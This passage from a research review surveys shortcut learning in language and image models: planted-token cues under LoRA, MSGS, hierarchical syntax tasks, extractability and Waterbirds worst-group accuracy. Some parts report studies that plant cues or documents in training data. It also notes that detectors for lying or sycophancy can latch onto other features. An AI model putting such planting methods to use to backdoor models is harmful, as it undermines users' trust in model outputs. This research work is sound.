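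But in the experiments with a planted token, the cue was common, appearing in 25% to 100% of the reviews in the affected class. Even the lowest rate amounts to 3,125 of the 12,500 reviews in one IMDB class, compared with ten tagged reviews in the "#weekend" example. The study shows that a cue can take up very little of each text and still control the prediction, but not how many examples a transformer needs to learn it.

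Its most discussed result is about rank. For the table, half the training reviews in one class contained the cue, either as a single token or as enough tokens to equal 10% of the review's length. The figures are the accuracy of a model with 335 million weights on a test set with the cue planted in the same way, minus its accuracy on clean reviews, in percentage points.

| Cue | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
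|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country name | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| One date | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| Country names, 10% of length | 8.25 | 4.40 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| Dates, 10% of length | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |

Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that a higher rank increases reliance on a faint cue and reduces reliance on a heavy one, though single dates are an exception here and the remaining datasets contain others. A later thesis, *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026), gives an informal explanation. It argues that the cue shifts a model's internal representation in roughly one direction, which even a rank-1 correction can exploit, while learning to read the text takes several directions. Extra rank therefore helps once the cue alone no longer accounts for the labels. The difficulty with this explanation is that the cue marked half the class in both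 halves of the table, so it accounted for the same labels whether it was faint or heavy.

A good part of the effect disappears with longer training. In the 22-million-weight model with heavy cues, the difference between rank 1 and rank 64 fell from 13.2 points after 500 training steps to 0.9 points after 30,000, so the low-rank model had mostly been slower to learn.

The measure is also hard to interpret, because the token always points to the right label in the planted test set, and a model that is already accurate without the token has little to gain from it. CommonsenseQA, another of the four tasks, has five answer classes, and the token marked half of one class, or about a tenth of the questions. A model that got this class right only when the token was present would gain 10 points. The smallest model gained 10.04 at ranks 16 and 32. A model that got 70% of the class right without the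 token could gain at most 3 points, and the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 gained between 3.0 and 3.5. Llama may therefore have used the token as consistently as the smallest model, although its gain was only a third as large.

For the same reason, a large gap in a strong model is a bad sign. Mistral Small, a pretrained model with 24 billion weights, had a gap of 12.3 points on IMDB. Only a quarter of the test reviews contained the cue, so the model must have misclassified about half of the affected class when the cue was missing. It had learned to treat the absence of dates as evidence for the other label. Fine-tuning all the weights also produced gaps, of 1.5 to 14.8 points in five models, so the problem is not limited to LoRA. Extensive pretraining does not stop a transformer from using a planted cue, but the study included no randomly initialised model, so pretraining may still reduce the effect.

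The thesis also reports an exception in CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with captions, which resisted visual cues when fine-tuning kept its original matching objective. The thesis suggests that this is because the captions do not mention the cue, so moving an image's representation towards the cue moves it away from its caption. The lowest nonzero rate planned for these experiments was 5%, which is still far more than a handful of images.

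### Cues in the answers of a chat model

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted cues in the answers that a model learns to give. They trained Llama 3 models of three sizes, up to 70 billion weights, using supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce approved answers, and DPO and KTO, which also use rejected answers. In one condition, the approved answers to questions about a document contained an irrelevant date. The cue was present in either 10% or 90% of the data.

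Cues of this type made little difference to accuracy. When the rate of irrelevant dates rose from 10% to 90%, average accuracy went from 39.9% to 42.3% with supervised fine-tuning, from 30.4% to 31.7% with KTO and from 31.1% to 30.2% with DPO. The largest drop, from 46.5% to 10.8%, came with supervised fine-tuning when most approved answers were "no answer", which is closer to teaching the model to refuse than to planting a shortcut.

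Shuieh and colleagues find that DPO and KTO do better in mathematics and supervised fine-tuning does better on documents. But they ran supervised fine-tuning for three passes and the other methods for one, and used a learning rate four to seven times higher for supervised fine-tuning, so the models also differed in how far they had moved from their starting weights. They did not test a condition without a cue, and their lowest rate, 10% of the data, is too high to count as rare. Results changed little between 10% and 90%, which could mean that the models ignored the cue at both rates or that they had already learned it at 10%.

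### Transformers compared with other image networks

Architecture may matter as much as pretraining. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a white square of 4 × 4 pixels to training images, in a different place for each class. They compared fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers on four datasets of small images. Accuracy was nearly perfect on test images with the square and much lower on those without it. The drop was largest for the transformers and smallest for the convolutional networks. Higher learning rates and longer training increased reliance on the square.

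Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) also used brightness as a cue in a follow-up, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*. They found that convolutional networks resisted the cue best at low learning rates. Vision transformers almost entirely ignored the real content of the images, especially if they lacked positional encodings, which tell the model where each patch of the image belongs.

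These results suggest that Yang and colleagues' counts may not apply to transformers, which might need fewer examples. But the cue was common in these experiments, and a vision transformer trained from scratch on a small dataset is often a poor classifier. If these transformers started from random weights, which the 2025 paper does not specify, they may have relied on the square because they had trouble learning anything else. In that case, pretraining could considerably reduce the difference between architectures.

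### Designing the missing comparison

Yang and colleagues' design would need few changes to compare pretrained and randomly initialised transformers. Both models would train on data with 0, 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100 tagged examples. Several counts are necessary because the ranking of the two models may reverse as the cue becomes more frequent, as it does in the linear model.

The choice of cue also matters more for a pretrained transformer than for one trained from scratch. A pretrained model may already associate weekends with pleasant things, so the tag "#weekend" could push a review towards "positive" before any fine-tuning, whereas a randomly initialised model has no prior associations with either the tag or a made-up string. Pairing each cue with the positive label in one run and the negative label in another would expose such a bias. Comparing a familiar word with an invented one would also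 help, since pretraining may make the familiar word easier to pick out.

Finally, the test should record how much the probability changes when the tag is added to examples with the opposite label. Mateos Salles and colleagues measured the gain in accuracy, and by that measure the pretrained model could look more resistant to the cue even if it used the tag every time.

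## Training data that fit two rules equally well

When the training data contain no counterexamples, the cue and the core feature both predict every label. To find out which rule a model has adopted, researchers train it on such ambiguous data and test it on examples where the two rules predict different labels. This design is called "poverty of the stimulus", after an argument about how children learn grammar from limited evidence. Tu and colleagues approximated it by deleting counterexamples from real data. Researchers who generate artificial sentences can leave out every counterexample or include an exact number.

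### Verb forms or the word "the"

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used this design for the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), which has 20 classification tasks that each combine one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In the task below, the linguistic feature is whether the main verb is in the "-ing" form, and the surface feature is whether the sentence contains the word "the".

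| Used for | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" form | Contains "the" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No | 0 |
| Testing | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No | 1 |
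| Testing | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes | 0 |

A model that relies on the word "the" classifies all the training sentences correctly and all the test sentences incorrectly. The sentences with label 0 also contain a verb ending in "-ing", in a subordinate clause, so the model has to identify the main verb rather than detect any word with that ending. It also cannot succeed by recognising a template, because the training and test sentences come from different templates.

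Warstadt and colleagues measure the outcome with a linguistic bias score, the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the true labels. The score is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic feature and −1 if it always follows the surface feature. When both labels are equally common and the model makes as many errors on one label as on the other, the score equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so an accuracy of 75% gives a score of 0.5.

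A low score could also mean that a model cannot detect the linguistic feature at all. Warstadt and colleagues therefore fine-tuned every model on each feature separately, with no competing feature in the data. Most models did almost perfectly, but those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two linguistic features, one of which was the presence of an adjective. The main results exclude the runs that failed this check.

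### Represented early, preferred late

The study covers 13 versions of RoBERTa. Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 of them, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The 13th is the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

With fully ambiguous training data, the 12 smaller-scale models mostly followed the surface features, although most had passed the check on the linguistic features. Only the public model showed a consistent linguistic bias, though it still often followed the surface feature. The models therefore needed far less text to learn to represent a linguistic feature than to learn to prefer it.

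They then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data (10, 30 or 100 of 10,000 sentences) with counterexamples. With enough counterexamples, most models switched from the surface rule to the linguistic one, and models with more pretraining needed fewer counterexamples to switch.

| Words of pretraining text | Counterexamples per 10,000 at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Switch still incomplete at 100 |
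| 10 million or 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Switch already under way at 0 |

This is good evidence that pretraining helps when counterexamples are rare. The shares of counterexamples are close to those in MNLI, where exceptions to the word-overlap rule make up at most 0.2% of the data. RoBERTa does worse on HANS than on MSGS, probably because entailment is harder. As Warstadt and colleagues point out, entailment requires a combination of syntax, word meaning and world knowledge, while each MSGS task depends on one grammatical feature.

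The number of counterexamples needed also varied with the surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length even when nothing in the data contradicted it, but they strongly favoured title case (The Cat Chased a Mouse). When title case competed with the presence of an irregular past-tense verb, the public model needed 10 counterexamples, the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100, and those pretrained on 1 million words never adopted the linguistic rule.

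The study has no randomly initialised model, so the models pretrained on 1 million words are the nearest substitute. The models also differed in more than the amount of pretraining text. Network size could vary with the amount of text, because large networks overfit small collections, and the public model's pretraining text included news and web pages that were not in the other models' text.

### Turning statements into questions

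In another group of studies, models produce a sentence instead of a label. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks to turn statements into questions, such as "The zebra does chuckle" into "Does the zebra chuckle?" The correct, hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, while a simpler, linear rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The two rules give the same result for every question in the training data, but their results differ when a relative clause follows the subject. The hierarchical rule turns "My unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks has eaten" into "Has my unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks eaten?", while the linear rule turns it into "Hasn't my unicorn that amused the yaks has eaten?"

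The training data also include statements that the network only has to copy. Some of these have a relative clause after the subject, so the network is trained on this type of sentence before the test, but never as a question.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained more than 3,500 recurrent networks, none of them pretrained. Small design choices had large effects. With one kind of attention, the median network chose the right auxiliary 78% of the time using one common type of recurrent unit and 5% of the time using another. For a third type of unit, with a different kind of attention, results ranged from 17% to 90% depending on the random seed. Only networks given the correct grammatical tree of each sentence favoured the hierarchical rule both when forming questions and when changing verbs from past to present tense. McCoy and colleagues conclude that human-like generalisation may require grammatical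 structure in the architecture, at least when a model learns from text alone.

*Coloring the Blank Slate* (Mueller, Frank and colleagues, 2022) tested whether pretraining could replace such an architecture. The tasks were forming questions and passives in English and German. In the passive task, the quail should become the subject of "Her walruses above my unicorns annoyed her quail". The linear rule moves the second noun to the front, which makes the unicorns the subject instead.

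The researchers fine-tuned two English models, T5 and BART, and their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART. They also trained small transformers from scratch and retrained the large models from randomised weights. The table gives the percentage of test sentences in which a model moved the right word to the front. The figures for the randomised models are the highest reached at any point in training.

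| Model | Questions, English | Questions, German | Passives, English | Passives, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, random start | 7 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| mT5, random start | 50 | 44 | 25 | 50 |
| mT5, pretrained | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| mBART, random start | 48 | 38 | 29 | 44 |
| mBART, pretrained | 59 | 82 | 80 | 98 |

The small transformer, which had only one layer, nearly always applied the linear rule when it got a test sentence wrong, so it had learned the shortcut. The randomised mT5 is the better control because it has the same architecture as the pretrained model. Its best score on English questions was 50%, about what it would get by choosing between the two auxiliaries at random. It had not learned the hierarchical rule, and it did not follow the linear rule consistently. Mueller and colleagues suggest that a network of this size would need orders of magnitude more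 training data to settle on any rule.

In the large architecture, pretraining replaced inconsistent behaviour with a reliable hierarchical rule. A comparison with the small transformer alone would therefore wrongly suggest that pretraining replaced one firm preference with another. The size of the difference is convincing because the randomised models had up to 500 passes through the data and the pretrained ones only 10. But the pretrained models did not all gain equally, and mBART averaged only 59% on English questions.

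A pretrained model might have memorised the answer from its pretraining text. To check, Mueller and colleagues searched 118.3 million English sentences from mT5's training collection for statements next to their matching questions. They found 13 such pairs with two auxiliaries, all consistent with the linear rule. From the frequency of these pairs and of relative clauses after the subject, they estimate that in all its English pretraining, mT5 saw about two pairs that contradict the linear rule. Single statements or questions with the relevant structure, an auxiliary and a relative clause on the subject, were far more common. They made up about 0.45% of the sample, which implies roughly 17 million in the 3.8 billion English sentences that mT5 saw. mT5 therefore had many chances to learn the structure but very few to learn the answer to the task.

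### Hierarchical rules without pretraining

Later experiments showed that small transformers can learn the hierarchical rule from ambiguous data without pretraining. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) kept training long after accuracy on ordinary test sentences had stopped improving. Average accuracy on sentences that separate the two rules rose from below 40% to nearly 90% for questions, and from below 50% to nearly 80% for verb tense. Networks of intermediate depth did best. Earlier work had used shallower or deeper networks and stopped training when accuracy on ordinary test sentences levelled off.

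The randomised mT5 failed even after 500 passes, so training time does not fully explain the failures. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* that the training objective also matters. They trained transformers from scratch with five objectives, and only language modelling, in which the model predicts every word of both the statement and the question, led to the hierarchical rule on all five tasks. Models trained this way averaged about 75% accuracy on English questions, with some seeds reaching 100%. Models that learned only to produce the question usually failed, even when the researchers varied their depth and width. Mueller and colleagues had trained their models to produce only the output sentence, which may explain some of the failures of their randomly initialised models.

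Ahuja and colleagues attribute the difference to simplicity bias. The linear rule is simpler for choosing one auxiliary, but a grammar with nested phrases may be the simplest way to account for every word in every sentence. Pretraining on ordinary text also trains a model to predict words throughout a sentence, so it could favour grammatical structure for the same reason.

A model that ends up following the hierarchical rule may still contain a subnetwork that follows the linear one. Ahuja and colleagues switched off selected attention heads (the parts of a layer that calculate attention) in a transformer with 30% accuracy on sentences where the two rules give different answers. Switching off one set of heads raised this accuracy to 100%, while switching off another lowered it to 0% without reducing accuracy on ordinary sentences. They could still find both subnetworks late in training. But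 when they added 10,000 counterexamples to the 100,000 training examples, they could no longer find a subnetwork that followed the linear rule. Counterexamples made up about 9% of this dataset, so we can't infer from this result what a few would do.

The other sentences in the training data can also determine which rule a model learns. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) changed the statements that the model had to copy but not the ambiguous questions. When no statement had a clause between the subject and its verb, none of the 50 random seeds produced a model that learned the hierarchical rule, but most seeds did when every statement had such a clause. The statements were indirect evidence for the hierarchical rule, because copying them does not contradict the linear rule for questions.

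Mixtures of the two kinds of statement gave unstable results. Models trained with some random seeds settled on one rule or the other, and others switched back and forth during training, although ordinary accuracy was perfect throughout. With clauses inside every copied statement, models memorised the sentence structures they had seen when there were fewer than five, but reliably learned the hierarchical rule when there were at least 50. Similarly, varied gaps led Kawata and colleagues' transformer to the general copying rule.

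Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, tested whether a learned preference for the hierarchical rule survives further training on ambiguous data. They trained small GPT-2-style models on 50 million tokens of Wikipedia text, either with or without sentences that reveal the hierarchical rule for matching verbs to subjects. They then continued training on English text with such sentences removed. On a test where guessing gives 50%, including the revealing sentences in the first stage raised accuracy from 56.0% to 61.5% when they were in English and from 52.8% to 54.5% when they were in German. Russian and Japanese sentences helped even less.

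The effect also depended on shared vocabulary. The preference did not transfer when both stages used English but the second gave every word a new number, which suggests that the model had tied the rule partly to particular words. However, the model had little pretraining, and Warstadt and colleagues' models also mostly preferred surface features after pretraining on 10 million to 100 million words.

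### Extractability and counterexamples

Warstadt and colleagues tested whether a model could learn a feature at all, but a model may learn one feature much more easily than another. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) measured how easily a model learns a feature, which they call its extractability. They proposed that whether a fine-tuned model uses the core feature or the cue depends on how extractable each is relative to the other, and on how many counterexamples the data contain.

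They measure extractability by minimum description length, or MDL. Imagine sending someone a list of labels that say which sentences have a feature, when the receiver already has the sentences. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, and both sides train the same classifier on the blocks sent so far. The better this classifier predicts the next block, the fewer bits the sender needs. For a feature with two values, the total is

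MDL = n₁ + Σₖ Σᵢ −log₂ pₖ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where n₁ is the number of labels in the first block, which cost one bit each. The first sum runs over the later blocks k and the second over the examples i in each block. The term pₖ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the classifier trained on the earlier blocks gives to the correct label.

In an invented example, 1,000 labels are split into blocks of 100, 300 and 600. Labels in the first block take 1 bit each for either feature. The classifier learns the cue quickly, so the cue's labels take 0.1 bits each in the second block and 0.02 in the third, for a total of 100 + 30 + 12 = 142 bits. The core feature's labels take 0.9 and then 0.5 bits each, for a total of 100 + 270 + 300 = 670 bits. The relative extractability of the core feature is MDL(cue) / MDL(core) = 142 / 670, or 0.21. A ratio above 1 would mean that the core feature was easier to learn than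 the cue.

Lovering and colleagues first tested this with a small recurrent network trained on sequences of numbers. The cue was whether a sequence contained a 2. When the core feature was whether it contained a 1, which is about as easy to learn, the network stopped relying on the cue once 0.1% of the examples contradicted it. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, which is much harder to learn than the cue (a ratio of about 0.001), the network still made errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the cue.

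Pretrained language models had to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 20 datasets. In one, the core feature was agreement between subject and verb, and the cue was an opening word such as "often". Each dataset began with 2,000 examples, and the share of counterexamples ranged from 0% to 50%. The measure for each dataset was the lowest share at which the model became almost perfect.

The models needed fewer counterexamples when the core feature was more extractable relative to the cue. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the core feature was easier to learn than the cue, the models used it without any counterexamples.

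This could explain why Warstadt and colleagues' models represented linguistic features long before they preferred them. A model might need only a little pretraining to learn a linguistic feature when nothing competes with it, but much more to learn that feature as easily as it detects the word "the". Izmailov and colleagues' MNLI results are consistent with this, since pretraining made the core feature easier to read out of BERT and the negation cue harder to read out.

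The correlations do not prove that extractability causes the choice, as Lovering and colleagues acknowledge. Some correlation is also to be expected because the two measurements overlap. For the language datasets, the researchers measured how hard the core feature was to learn by training the model to separate counterexamples from examples that have both features, and a model has to make the same distinction to do well on the stress test. They did not include a randomly initialised transformer, so the experiment does not show how much pretraining had changed the ratio.

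The account partly holds under reinforcement learning, where a model produces text and receives a score instead of learning from labelled examples. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. In one task, each prompt began with a rating. The model earned a high reward for a positive continuation if the rating was above 6 out of 10, and for a negative continuation otherwise. The cue was the word "review" next to the rating.

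Without counterexamples, reward on the separating prompts rose with the relative extractability of the core feature. Three tasks needed counterexamples, at rates of 1%, 5% and 50% in order of increasing difficulty. But models that learned to ignore the cue did not always learn the core feature. On most tasks, more counterexamples did not reliably improve results on prompts with the core feature but not the cue. In the hardest task, reward also fell on prompts with both features, perhaps because the model had learned to write negative text every time. Cruz and colleagues excluded runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, so the reported results come from the more successful runs.

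### Ranking features by strength

In 2026, researchers applied the same design to many pairs of text features, using Qwen3-1.7B, a pretrained language model with 1.7 billion weights. For one pair, they fine-tuned the model to separate Spanish code from English prose, which it could do by language or by the presence of code. When they then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, it classified mostly by language.

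They repeated this with 37 features in 663 pairs, training on both possible pairings of the features' values. The result of each contest was D, the average log-odds with which the model followed feature A over feature B on the two kinds of text it had not seen. One number per feature, its strength s, predicted most of the results:

D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B).

As with chess ratings, the difference between two strengths, D, determines the odds. If language had a strength of 8 and code a strength of 3, D would be 5, which corresponds to odds of about 148 to 1 for language. Strengths estimated without a given pair still predicted the winner of that pair 92.4% of the time. Spanish versus English was among the strongest features, along with leetspeak (spelling with numbers in place of letters). Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest, so a classifier meant to detect them could easily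 learn something else. The order was similar in four other pretrained models, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.92.

Giving each feature a single strength does not fully explain which feature a model follows. For some pairs, models switched to the other feature when the researchers reversed which values went together. When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of the fine-tuned models gave nearly every text the same label, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model followed. AI agents ran most of the experiments, and no human reviewed the code in detail, so the overall ranking is more trustworthy than any single result.

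The researchers also added counterexamples labelled by the weaker feature. The number of counterexamples mattered rather than their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues found for planted documents. In another test, the researchers added one of the two missing kinds of text to the training data, such as Spanish prose labelled as prose. The model then classified the remaining kind correctly for 69% of feature pairs, but usually failed when the two features differed in strength by more than about 12.7.

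These experiments did not include a randomly initialised transformer, so it is unknown how much of the ranking comes from pretraining. One remedy that does depend on pretraining is to name the intended feature in the instructions, for example by asking the model to separate code from prose. Fine-tuning then usually moved the model towards that feature. A randomly initialised model could not benefit, because it would not yet have learned what the words in the instructions meant.

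## Image classifiers tested on their worst group

In the text experiments, models with more pretraining usually needed fewer counterexamples. Researchers have tested whether this also holds for images, mostly on Waterbirds, where the cue is the background, and CelebA, where it is gender. They usually report worst-group accuracy.

### Ten times as many pretraining images

Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned transformers and convolutional networks on Waterbirds after pretraining on either ImageNet-1k (1.3 million images) or ImageNet-21k (about 13 million). The transformers were ViT, designed by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, and DeiT, which has the same architecture. The convolutional networks were from the BiT family. A later journal version added newer models, including the transformers DeiT-III and Swin and the convolutional network ConvNeXt. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds,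 in per cent.

| Model | Type | Weights (millions) | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B/16 (1k), ViT-B/16 (21k) | Transformer | 86 | 44.6 | 89.3 |
| BiT R50x3 | Convolutional | 211 | 60.3 | 80.5 |
| DeiT-III Base | Transformer | 86 | 69.6 | 82.5 |
| Swin Base | Transformer | 87 | 61.7 | 87.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 88 | 66.1 | 76.7 |

DeiT and ViT differ in both the data and the augmentation (random changes to the images) used in pretraining, so the 45-point difference in the first row is not purely an effect of data. Each of the other rows compares two versions of one model family. Across the twelve such pairs in the journal version, the larger dataset raised worst-group accuracy by 6 to 28 points.

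The larger dataset also differs in content. Izmailov and colleagues point out that its categories include many of the bird types in Waterbirds. Some of the gain may therefore come from labelled training on the core feature, bird type.

Gains were smaller on CelebA, where the task was recognising grey hair. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, ViT-B/16 reached 94.1% on the worst group and BiT R50x3 reached 89.8%. Ghosal and colleagues argue that transformers benefit more from the larger dataset, because DeiT-III Base gained 6.5 points from it and BiT R50x3 only 1.5. The evidence for a difference between architectures is weak, however, because among the smaller models the two BiT models gained more (4.6 and 4.9 points) than the two DeiT-III models (2.9 and 4.2).

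### Transformers compared with convolutional networks

The 2022 preprint concluded that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks after large-scale pretraining and less robust after pretraining on ImageNet-1k. Later results don't support either claim well. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds and found no qualitative difference between the two types. Their best convolutional network, a large ConvNeXt pretrained on both ImageNet datasets, reached 88.9%, almost the same as ViT-B/16. Among models pretrained only on ImageNet-1k, all three sizes of DeiT-III did better than all three BiT models, though the smallest was ahead by only a fraction of a point.

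Training settings can matter more than architecture. Ghosal and colleagues found that a set of random image changes called RandAugment raised the small DeiT-III from 76.2% to 81.2%. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised the same model only to 77.6% and lowered the smallest BiT from 75.1% to 40.8%. They also fine-tuned ViT with ten times the learning rate they used for BiT. The 9-point lead of ViT-B/16 over BiT R50x3 could easily depend on such choices.

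The preprint attributes the robustness of ViT to attention. The researchers multiplied the attention weights of successive layers to see which patches of an image received the most weight. In ViT-B/16, patches everywhere in the image gave the most weight to the beak, claws and feathers, even for a waterbird on land. In the smallest ViT, which scored 71.7% on its worst group, the background received the most weight when the bird and background did not match. Robustness reportedly dropped sharply when each patch could attend only to nearby patches.

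These maps show what a successful transformer does, but not that attention is why it succeeds. Similar maps for a BiT network also highlight the bird in common combinations and the background in a rare one. Swin computes attention within local windows and still reached 87.5%, and the large ConvNeXt has no attention layers.

### What a frozen network already contains

Ghosal and colleagues also tested whether pretrained features are enough without fine-tuning, by freezing each network and training only a linear classifier on top. Worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 68.3% for ViT-B/16 and from 85.5% to 35.9% for the small ViT, so they concluded that strong pretrained features do not fully explain ViT's robustness.

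In the ordinary Waterbirds training set, the background predicts the label 95% of the time. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) instead trained a linear classifier on validation images with equal numbers from every group. Using features from a frozen ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) pretrained on ImageNet-1k, it reached 88.7% accuracy on its worst group, compared with 74.9% after ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network. The pretrained representation thus already contained the core feature, and training a linear classifier on the biased set led it to use the background as well.

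Izmailov and colleagues reached 94% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with a frozen ConvNeXt, and 94.3% when they fine-tuned it on the dataset before refitting the last layer. They warn against using Waterbirds as the main measure of how well a model learns features, since a strong pretrained model hardly has to learn any. CelebA requires more feature learning. A frozen ResNet-50 reached 73.1% on it, and fine-tuning before the refit raised this to 88.3%.

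Holstege and colleagues found that whitening a frozen representation also had different effects on the two datasets. On Waterbirds, it improved average accuracy, with each group weighted equally, for two methods of refitting the last layer. On CelebA, it lowered that average by up to 0.8 points for some methods.

### The same network from random weights

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on both datasets. They measured worst-group accuracy after ordinary training and again after refitting the last layer on balanced data. All figures are percentages.

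| | Waterbirds, pretrained | Waterbirds, random start | CelebA, pretrained | CelebA, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 6.9 | 46.9 | 39.8 |
| Last layer refitted | 92.9 | 53.9 | 88.3 | 85.0 |

Pretraining made a difference of 68 points on Waterbirds but only 7 on CelebA, where the task was to identify blond hair. Refitting the last layer brought the randomly initialised network close to the pretrained one on CelebA, so it had learned to represent hair colour. On Waterbirds, refitting brought it to only 53.9%, barely better than guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that Waterbirds has too few training images to learn good features from scratch (4,795, compared with 162,770 in CelebA).

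Izmailov and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained a ResNet-50 from random weights and from four kinds of ImageNet pretraining. Pretraining with labels gave the best results, but three methods without labels came close. The randomly initialised network was far behind on Waterbirds but only a little behind on CelebA.

It was also far behind on FMOW, where the task is to recognise 62 types of building and land use in satellite images. FMOW has about 77,000 training images, so the total number of images cannot be the whole explanation. But that is only about 1,200 images per type, and the types are probably harder to tell apart than blond and dark hair. FMOW is also a less direct test of shortcuts, because its groups are regions of the world, and a low score for Africa, for example, may just mean that the model saw few African images.

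Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested whether larger networks help by varying the depth and width of convolutional networks and BERT, starting from both pretrained and random weights. Larger pretrained models consistently did better on the worst groups of Waterbirds and MNLI. A pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. Larger randomly initialised models did neither better nor worse than smaller ones. On two CelebA tasks, size made no significant difference even with pretraining. Extra size therefore seems to help when pretraining has given the model something useful to store.

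Few researchers have trained vision transformers from scratch on these benchmarks. The 2022 preprint has no such models in its main comparisons, but Ghosal and colleagues added three ViT and three BiT models trained from scratch in the journal version. All six classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, but their average test accuracy was 54% to 73%. The paper lists their worst-group accuracies as 0.01 to 0.1 in a column of percentages. Classifying a single image correctly in the smallest test group would give an accuracy of about 0.16%, so these figures are probably proportions, meaning 1% to 10%. Under either reading, all six models misclassified about 90% or more of the images in their worst group.

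### Lack of skill or preference for the cue

A network may classify waterbirds on land poorly because it relies on the background, or because it cannot recognise waterbirds at all. An experimenter can separate these explanations by training the same network on a version of the data in which the background does not predict the type of bird. The errors that remain come from failure to recognise the birds, and the additional errors of a network trained on the biased data come from reliance on the background.

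Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, ran this comparison with pretrained and randomly initialised networks. They either gave each image a random background or altered 127 of every 128 images so the background matched the bird. They did the equivalent with gender in CelebA, and with a handwritten digit blended into the corner of CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the average error, in per cent, on test images where the cue carries no information. DeiT-Ti is a small transformer, and the other two networks are convolutional.

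| Task and network | Pretrained, trained without cue | Pretrained, trained with cue | Random start, trained without cue | Random start, trained with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-18 | 2.1 | 18.2 | 7.1 | 36.7 |
| Waterbirds, VGG-11 | 2.5 | 25.3 | 4.9 | 35.2 |
| CelebA, DeiT-Ti | 5.8 | 20.4 | 7.1 | 22.3 |
| CIFAR-10 with faint digit, DeiT-Ti | 3.2 | 7.8 | 18.4 | 25.2 |
| CIFAR-10 with strong digit, DeiT-Ti | 3.4 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 63.3 |

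The Waterbirds results show that a randomly initialised network can learn the core feature from so few images. Without the cue, ResNet-18 classified 92.9% of the test images correctly. Waterbirds make up about 22% of the images, so even if every error was on a waterbird, the network still recognised about two thirds of them.

With the cue, the randomly initialised ResNet-18 had an error 18.5 points higher than the pretrained one. Without the cue, the gap was only 5 points, so about three quarters of the 18.5 points came from the randomly initialised network's stronger response to the background. The proportion was similar for VGG-11. On Waterbirds, pretraining therefore made these convolutional networks better classifiers and also reduced their reliance on the cue.

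Kirichenko and colleagues' network had hardly any usable bird features after training from scratch, but it had trained on the biased data, where the background made such features mostly unnecessary. They also trained a whole network from scratch on balanced validation images, and its worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%. The smallest validation group has 133 images, so the balanced set had at most 532. The number of images a network needs to learn bird features may be somewhere between that and the roughly 6,000 that Tsoy and Konstantinov used.

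For transformers, inability to learn the task is a better explanation of the failure on Waterbirds. Tsoy and Konstantinov could not get DeiT-Ti to train from scratch on this dataset, even though they used separate settings for pretrained and randomly initialised models. It did train from scratch on CelebA, with about 100,000 images, and there pretraining made little difference to its reliance on gender, which raised its error by 14.6 points with pretraining and 15.2 without.

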